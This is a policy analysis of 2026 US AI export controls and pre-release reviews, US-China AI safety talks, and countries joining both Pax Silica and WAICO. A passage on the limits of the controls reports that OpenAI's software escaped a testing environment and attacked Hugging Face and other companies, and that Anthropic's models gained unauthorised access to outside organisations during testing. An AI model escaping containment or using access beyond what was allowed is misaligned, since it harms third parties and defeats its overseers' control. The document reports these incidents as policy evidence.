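| Executive order on frontier models | Signed 2 June | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Yes, but its review framework was unfinished |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June–9 July | Informal request that OpenAI accepted | No |
| White House selection of early users | Reported 17 July | Informal pressure, which the White House denies | Unclear |
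| Review of closed models | Discussed 4 August | Officially voluntary | No |

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review. They would develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners. The order assigns work to the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and Commerce, among others. It does not mention the State Department, so the officials recruiting partners abroad had no guaranteed say over who would get the models.

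The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. White House officials cite this clause as proof that companies need no permission to release a model, but it limits only what that section authorises. A later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies did not follow the order's pathway.

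The review is therefore voluntary in law, but a company that refuses it takes a risk. It is hard to say how large that risk is, because no company is known to have refused. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted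 to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others.

After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light", but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". "Informal pressure" describes the GPT-5.6 episode better than either account. Although no law obliged OpenAI to wait, it received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models overnight. Lutnick himself used the language of permission, writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze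 and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The day after the WAICO signing, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. According to one person, the White House would exercise this control through "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws together. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes the White House's response that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Because the sources are anonymous and the White House denies the central claim, the report is only moderate evidence that officials had a veto. If they did,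 it applied to American companies as well as foreign ones.

The deadline for the review framework passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta at the White House to settle the framework. BSS's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) summarised press reports that the review would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, and would exempt open-weight ones. The likely reason for the exemption was competition with China, since Trump had said the week before that he did not want restrictions to put the United States in second place.

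As of mid-October, the US government had not published the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unknown which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign governments choosing between Pax Silica and WAICO that autumn could not look up the terms for receiving the next American model.

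### What officials said in defence of the curbs

The formal reason for the June directive, given in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Others stressed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that it had refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

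Whatever the State Department had thought of Commerce's curbs in June, Helberg, its most senior official on AI partnerships, also defended them in late July, even though he was recruiting foreign partners. He said the curbs had been brief and were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026).

The concern about infrastructure is well founded, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic says that it is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that only the most skilled human experts can match it. HSF Kramer cites reports that Mythos had found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. If attackers get such a tool first, they can use unfixed flaws to break into banks, hospitals and power companies. Restricting access for a period gives defenders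 time to fix them. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, so the dispute was mostly about Fable 5 and who should decide when safeguards are good enough.

Officials also have a fair argument for acting before they know all the facts. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, describes the cautious course as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical merits later. This approach suits a closed model because its developer can restore access within a day, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. But the argument justifies a pause only for as long as the checking takes. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do everything that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but other laboratories could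 have repeated the comparison quickly, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

Anthropic and several of the directive's critics agree with officials that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they want Congress to define that power. Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposes a security review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against political interference. Mayer Brown suggests the smaller step of having BIS publish its technical threshold for concern and apply it to every developer. When members of both parties pressed Kessler in July on whether BIS should write rules in advance, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The private letter has the advantage of speed, but a published threshold would be nearly as fast, since BIS could still act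 at once when a model crossed it.

### How much security the controls could buy

The directive took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find holes in their own systems lost it for two weeks, while attackers kept the tools they already had. The 26 June exemption largely corrected this, which suggests Commerce could have started with a list of trusted users.

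Nationality was also a poor way to sort safe users from dangerous ones. R Street, another Washington think tank, points out that inspectors can check the serial numbers of exported equipment and visit the place where it is supposed to be. A cloud provider has only a user's account and internet address to check, and a cheap commercial service can disguise the address. The directive also did not stop an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad. A foreign intelligence agency could get around these obstacles more easily than an ordinary customer could.

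None of the measures slowed the development of more capable models. Anthropic could keep training its next system while the public had no access to Fable 5. The review in Trump's order begins only when a model is nearly ready for release, but some dangers arise earlier. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped from a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its models had targeted three more companies, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing. Rules about foreign customers or public release would not have prevented these incidents.

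Officials could reply that they never meant to slow development, and the June order does promise to speed up American AI. It is fairer to judge the controls by whether they keep dangerous abilities from hostile users for long enough to matter, which depends heavily on open-weight models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still help with these, but only at the right chokepoints. Washington cannot decide whether a Chinese model is published. The August framework would also exempt American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, even though the government would review the models that are easiest to withdraw.

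On 17 July, 38 days after the release of Fable 5, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the June directive, now warned against too many rules, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." Kimi K3 may well have been far behind Mythos 5 at hacking, since strong general performance doesn't guarantee that skill. But if a rival's open-weight model is only 38 days behind, a full 30-day government review would leave the trusted partners about a week with the American model before anyone could download something comparable.

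## The case for AI talks with Beijing

Washington cannot use export controls to decide what Chinese laboratories release. If a Chinese open-weight model helps criminals break into banks, American officials can improve the banks' defences or try to persuade Beijing to be more careful about what its companies publish. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks between their governments. By early December the governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the presidents had reached a loosely worded understanding about military AI. These results are modest, but the more cautious supporters of talks had asked for little more.

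### Bessent's argument

Bessent made the American case for talks to CNBC on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. He said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April, and US officials feared that somebody would use its hacking abilities to disrupt financial markets. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix flaws in their software. So Bessent had a reason to want Chinese cooperation apart from his role in the trade negotiations.

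Neither country can contain this danger alone. A gang can use a model from either country to attack a bank in the other, so each government has an interest in the other's safeguards. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, made much the same point for the Carnegie Endowment just before the summit, and expected Chinese models to have abilities comparable to Mythos's soon. The argument works even if the two governments distrust each other, which makes it a good basis for talks.

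Bessent also said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead. He said the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading. He called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". He expected to start from American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". On this view, the leading country risks little by talking because the other side would mostly adopt its methods.

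The claim about the American lead is weaker than the claim about shared danger, because nine weeks after the interview Kimi K3 had largely closed the gap, at least in general ability. But the case for talks doesn't depend on that lead. If Chinese models catch up, they become more dangerous in the wrong hands, and Washington has more reason to discuss them. A smaller lead would mainly reduce what American negotiators could hope to get.

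Bessent said in May that he wanted as much innovation as possible with the highest level of safety. He never offered to slow American AI down. The dialogue he described in a November speech included no commitment to do so, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### What Beijing wanted

China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that should promote AI's development together and improve its governance, Xinhua reported. Guo treated the two countries as equals, while Bessent had described talks in which the United States would set the standard. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the summit for bringing a more pragmatic approach to AI within a broader effort to stabilise relations.

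Analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing had more specific aims: to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models (Reuters, via AsiaOne). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that by July Anthropic's Project Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, with no Chinese institutions among them, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks therefore had to prepare for attacks without the tool that American banks could use to find their own weaknesses, which helps explain Beijing's interest in Mythos.

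A single anonymous source told Reuters that China wanted real engagement and technical discussions from the Americans instead of political talks. Beijing's choice of envoy does not clearly support this account. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. In September it sent He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads its trade negotiations. Senior politicians can open talks and leave the details to specialists, but the participants named in public accounts of the September meeting all dealt mainly with trade and finance.

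Besides terrorism, the Americans were concerned about intellectual property. On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that the United States was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, which he called unacceptable. He was probably referring to distillation. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in September, alongside the risks of frontier models.

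### The agreement on an incident channel

In July the two governments were still deciding the agenda, the location and most of the participants. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

By early September the plan was firmer, according to *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report published by the Deccan Chronicle. Two people briefed on the planning expected mid-September talks devoted entirely to AI. One of them said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. A White House official denied that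 any AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September.

The official seems to have been right in a narrow sense. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent, He and Greer met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan to prepare for Xi's visit. The agenda covered AI, the trade truce and China's exports of critical minerals, according to an Al Jazeera report, *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). There is no sign of a separate meeting on AI. Xinhua's report on the day, Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after several on trade.

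Bessent used the meeting to propose that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (*US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, CNA, 2026).

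Beijing accepted within a week, and on 26 September the two governments announced that they would create a channel for such alerts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported agreement on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November. That wording suggests that Beijing counted the New York exchange as a round. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also said that the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that Xinhua's announcement did not use.

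Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. If a system like the OpenAI software that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick explanation from Washington could stop them from retaliating, provided it reached the people who would give the order.

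The two governments had not publicly settled these points by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger one. A government may be reluctant to report an incident that reveals a weakness in its best models, or an ability it wants to keep secret. The channel is most likely to work when staying silent would be more dangerous than reporting for the country that had the accident, as in the example of an apparent attack on a power company.

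### What happened in November

Bessent raised expectations for the November round in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

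The presidents met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It is unclear whether specialists held a separate round of talks that month. In his public account of the meeting, Bessent described an agreement between the two leaders but didn't mention a session of experts or any exchange of testing methods. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round. If so, the round produced a political understanding instead of the technical work that Bessent had led people to expect and Beijing had reportedly wanted.

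The understanding was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on CNBC on 20 November and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but later in the same interview said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target would fall under the first wording but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

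It also addressed a different danger from the one Bessent had described in May, because a promise about how armies use AI does not keep models away from hackers or terrorists. Bessent still worried about hackers, and told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. But he said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and did not present the talks as a way to make Chinese models safer.

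The two presidents did not move closer on wider rules for AI. At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Their meeting was friendly and included a brief hug, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They would next have a chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

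### Why the 2024 talks led nowhere

Sceptics can point out that the two countries had tried AI talks before. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to open an AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met once, in Geneva, in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue did not continue after Trump returned to office.

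Researchers who favour talks disagree about what went wrong. Singer blames a mismatch in Geneva, where the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American delegation, saying that general diplomatic and National Security Council officials ran the channel without support from institutions that had both the skill to judge frontier models and authority over them. Governments could fix a mismatch by choosing better delegations, but building the missing institutions would take years.

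Singer expects better results mainly because China has begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. This is good evidence that Chinese specialists could have a useful conversation with American ones, but weaker evidence that Beijing would include them in talks, and the New York meeting gave little sign that it would.

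So far the new talks have achieved slightly more than the old ones. The Shenzhen understanding resembles the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but covers a much wider range of military decisions, less precisely. The incident channel is new, but the 2024 dialogue also looked promising until the administration changed. A better test will be whether officials are still using the channel in a few years.

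### The missing agencies

The Asia Society's analysts think the talks would face a practical obstacle even if both presidents wanted them to succeed, because neither government has one institution that can test frontier models, weigh the security and industrial consequences, and speak with enough authority to make an agreement last. They call this the "expertise-authority gap".

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing models, through voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But it cannot block a release, and it is politically weak. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The National Security Agency has far more influence and considerable AI expertise, but an intelligence agency is not an obvious partner for early talks with China. The Treasury has only a small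 staff to lead the talks.

China has a similar problem. Its cyberspace regulator, industry ministry, foreign ministry, security services and armed forces all have a stake in AI policy, but Beijing has not clearly given any agency the job of judging the risks of frontier models. American testers who want to compare results may therefore struggle to find a counterpart who can also speak for the Chinese government.

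The Asia Society proposes building the relationship in layers over at least one or two years. Expert bodies would compare their tests while security officials and diplomats supervised, and governments would begin with narrow measures against risks that both already recognise. Cyberattacks are a sensitive subject because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and the distillation of American models. Talks on nuclear and biological weapons may be more promising, since neither government wants to help anyone else build them. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency also has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Bessent nevertheless started with cyberattacks, probably because Mythos had made them more urgent.

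MacCarthy and Schonander would require less of the institutions. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and share ways of testing models and reducing risks, with senior officials present to give the meetings authority. This is a convincing reply on testing, because specialists can explain how a test works without the power to bind their governments. It is less convincing for the incident channel, because whoever receives a warning may have to get a decision from several competing agencies within hours.

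### Promises that are hard to check

A serious objection to any agreement that restricts AI is that compliance would be hard to verify. A government cannot see whether another country's laboratories test their models honestly or whether its officers really review targeting decisions, whereas it can count missile silos from space. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has said the talks should aim for some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations and other dangers. Under either plan, neither side could be sure the other was complying.

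MacCarthy and Schonander avoid most of the problem by not asking for such promises. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who recommends that each country adopt the safety measures it considers worthwhile for its own reasons and tell the other what it has learned. Neither gives anything up in exchange, so a country would gain little by cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander also suggest that the governments might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens, which is close to what Bessent proposed two months later. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model for any broader understanding.

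Parallel talks cannot make either country do something it doesn't want to do, which is a particular problem for Bessent's original aim. The easiest way for a terrorist group to get a powerful model is to download one, and almost all Chinese models are open. Yet MacCarthy and Schonander advise against using the talks to press China to restrict open models. They argue that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the Trump administration encourages open models at home. They would rather the two countries work together to make open models harder to misuse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

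Talks of this kind would leave the main route open unless Beijing decided to close it. It might, since Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering curbs on foreign access to their most powerful models over hacking concerns. American specialists could help them judge which models are dangerous enough to withhold. That would be worthwhile, but it depends on the kind of technical exchange that had yet to produce any public results.

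Talks also carry some risk of revealing too much. Singer would keep certain details secret, including how testers try to make models disclose sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He also rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire agree that export controls should stay out of the talks. The administration largely followed this approach. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

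Keeping the talks separate from the wider relationship has been harder. In July, Reuters reported that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as national security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The trade truce alone could explain that restraint, but the more the administration values its AI dialogue, the more reason it has not to blacklist those companies.

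## The case for joining both organisations, and whether the memberships conflict

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and WAICO three weeks apart in the summer of 2026, and no change in its status had become public by early December. Neither body's published terms forbid membership of both. The State Department's objection is political, because its officials doubt that a government can be a trusted partner while it works with China on AI. They have a reasonable case on data centres and technical standards, but hardly any case on uranium.

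### What the founding agreement sets up

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Almost a year passed before any country formally announced it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke at the opening of the next conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which gave the new body some prestige but did not make it part of the UN.

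WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty, so it has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, summarises the terms. A Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. WAICO's leadership and governance were still unsettled after 37 countries had signed, so it was unclear how much influence an ordinary member would have.

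The agreement gives WAICO three priorities. The first is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI systems with countries that can supply them, and to encourage members to build open-source software together. The third is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of digital policy goals that UN members adopted in 2024. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to the list. A draft that Kazakhstan released for public comment limited all this work to civilian purposes, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

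These are mostly subjects for cooperation, and a member could probably do its part by sending officials to meetings and engineers to courses. Kazakhstan's official summary of the agreement mentions no commitments on sharing data, giving access to computing, buying particular products or transferring controlled technology, as The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out.

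| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
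| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The table follows SESEC's list, which official Chinese statements partly confirm. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the signing, it named only six of the listed founders (China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia). An official notice, which Fudan University reposted as *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), confirms all eight later signatories.

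Kazakhstan is probably the only country that belongs to both organisations. Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing the Kazakh AI ministry, names Qatar and Egypt among the founders, which would put Qatar in both as well, since it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in January. But this is probably a mistake, because TNW's count of ten African and twelve Asian founders besides Russia exactly matches SESEC's list, which includes neither Qatar nor Egypt.

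### China's case for the organisation

Most countries cannot build a frontier model and will have to get their AI from somebody else. China argues that these countries should still have a say in the rules and a fair chance to benefit. In June its State Council Information Office described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). TNW reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China presents itself as speaking for developing countries "left behind in the AI race".

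WAICO's openness is an advantage for countries that Washington has little reason to court. Lesotho and Togo do not make chips or run large investment funds, so they would struggle to show what they could add to Pax Silica, but they could join WAICO without having to show this. WAICO also does not require its members to adopt a particular political system, since its agreement stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

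Xi also pledged at the July conference that China would invite 5,000 people from developing countries for AI training over five years and set up AI application centres with regional organisations in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. A thousand training places a year among more than a hundred countries would average fewer than ten per country. That could still help a small ministry with almost no AI specialists, but it will not transform a large economy.

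China's open-weight models are probably worth much more. A government can download one, adapt it to a local language and run it on its own servers, so citizens' data doesn't have to go abroad and no foreign official can switch the model off. At a UN meeting on AI in early July, China described its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The United States, by contrast, warned that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs.

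The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese research group, makes the fullest case against the American approach. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the institute contrasts a Chinese approach that offers models without geopolitical conditions with an American one built on export controls and exclusive groups. The institute also says WAICO will have a fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, and will help members respond to cross-border AI attacks.

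Some of this is unreliable. The institute says that the White House extended export controls to the weights of frontier models in July 2026, but the United States was not enforcing any such control then. The fund also looks more like a plan than a benefit members can count on, because Kazakhstan's summary mentions no commitment on computing. But the institute does not treat the two camps as incompatible. It says China and the United States could still work together on civilian technical standards, training in developing countries and the control of AI that could help make bioweapons.

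### Beijing's influence, and its own limits on access

WAICO's seat in Shanghai will give Chinese officials regular contact with its staff, but the members' uneven technical skills matter more. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the best in the world, so when WAICO's working groups draft a standard, most of the people who understand the leading systems will probably be Chinese. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and asks whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

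That could happen without Beijing winning a contested vote. If a country's hospitals bought software built to a standard that Chinese suppliers already met, other suppliers would have to adapt their products or lose the business. After a few years, switching would be expensive. A member could refuse to adopt the standard, but a government that joined because it lacked experts might not notice the problem in time.

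This objection is weaker for a country that would otherwise have to follow rules richer countries wrote without it. China may dominate WAICO, but members have seats on its Council, while most of them have no seat in the G7. The value of those Council seats depends on the organisation's voting rules and leadership, which are not yet settled.

Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, which would threaten what China offers more directly, though Beijing is not known to have adopted any. A health ministry that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running a service on it indefinitely, but the service would fall behind as better versions stayed in China.

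WAICO members might be exempt from the plan, since a TechCentral headline described it as "blocking the West" and few members are Western. An exemption would make membership far more valuable, but it would also make access to China's models a reward for joining the right group, which is what Chinese commentators accuse the United States of doing. Without an exemption, poorer members would lose one of their best reasons for joining.

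### What a government gains from belonging to both

Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the president of Uzbekistan, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies have the most advanced chips and models, while China has open-source models that are much cheaper, "and we would like to have access to both" (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026). Uzbekistan is a WAICO founder and has not joined Pax Silica, but it wants to work more closely with the United States on AI.

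Joining both organisations is a sensible way for a developing country to buy technology. It can use the best chips where performance matters and free models where it needs to save money. It can also negotiate better prices if both superpowers want its business, and it has an alternative if one of them cuts it off, as Washington briefly did in June. The American side also offers investment to countries with minerals to sell.

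But a government can get most of these things without joining either organisation. Countries get American chips through commercial deals and US export licences. Anyone can download an open-weight model. China offers its training places to developing countries in general, and its new centres will work with regional organisations that include Pax Silica members. Singapore and the Philippines belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Qatar and the UAE belong to the Arab League, so all four could take part in the Chinese programme without joining WAICO.

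Membership mainly adds influence over the rules, some useful contacts and the goodwill of the superpower that issued the invitation. The State Department could therefore tell governments that want both memberships that they would lose very little technology by leaving WAICO. But a country that left could also go on using Chinese models, sending its engineers to Chinese courses and buying Chinese equipment, so the draft letter would have changed the membership lists without doing much to reduce China's role.

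A cautious government could ask the WAICO Council for observer status, which would let it follow the discussions without signing the agreement. The draft letter's objection is to "membership" in competing initiatives, so it would not literally apply to an observer, though American officials might not accept the distinction.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has treated AI as a national project since mid-2025. According to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev set up an AI council and then a ministry under Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev. An AI law took effect in January 2026. Oil accounts for about half of the country's exports, and the government hopes that AI will make the existing economy work better and eventually become an export industry.

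Madiyev signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington on 25 June. In its announcement, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), the Kazakh government said it wanted investment, new technology partners and a way to move beyond selling raw materials. It hopes to process critical minerals at home and make components for batteries and semiconductors.

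The same ministry had prepared the draft WAICO agreement for public comment, which closed on 15 July, and Madiyev signed the agreement in Shanghai the next day. So the ministry must have been preparing to join WAICO within weeks of signing the Declaration, and possibly before. Tokayev told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, reports that he also proposed Kazakhstan's capital, Astana, as WAICO's regional centre.

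Joining both bodies fits Kazakhstan's long-standing policy of keeping practical relations with every major power, which its officials call "multi-vector". The country lies between Russia and China and has good reasons not to depend on either. Siding only with the distant United States would be a large and risky break with that policy.

Kazakhstan has a lot to offer Pax Silica, although little of it involves AI directly. In 2025 it produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia. Its Ulba plant makes nuclear fuel pellets and beryllium, tantalum and niobium products. Kazakhstan also lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route across the Caspian Sea to Europe. A planned factory would produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, with Japan's Mitsubishi as a long-term buyer,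 and a tungsten mine has American support, but neither is supplying anyone yet.

Kazakhstan's AI plans depend on American hardware. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. In June, Madiyev's ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says the site will eventually have 100,000 advanced chips and cost $10 billion. Another initial agreement followed on 2 October, and he plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into service in 2027.

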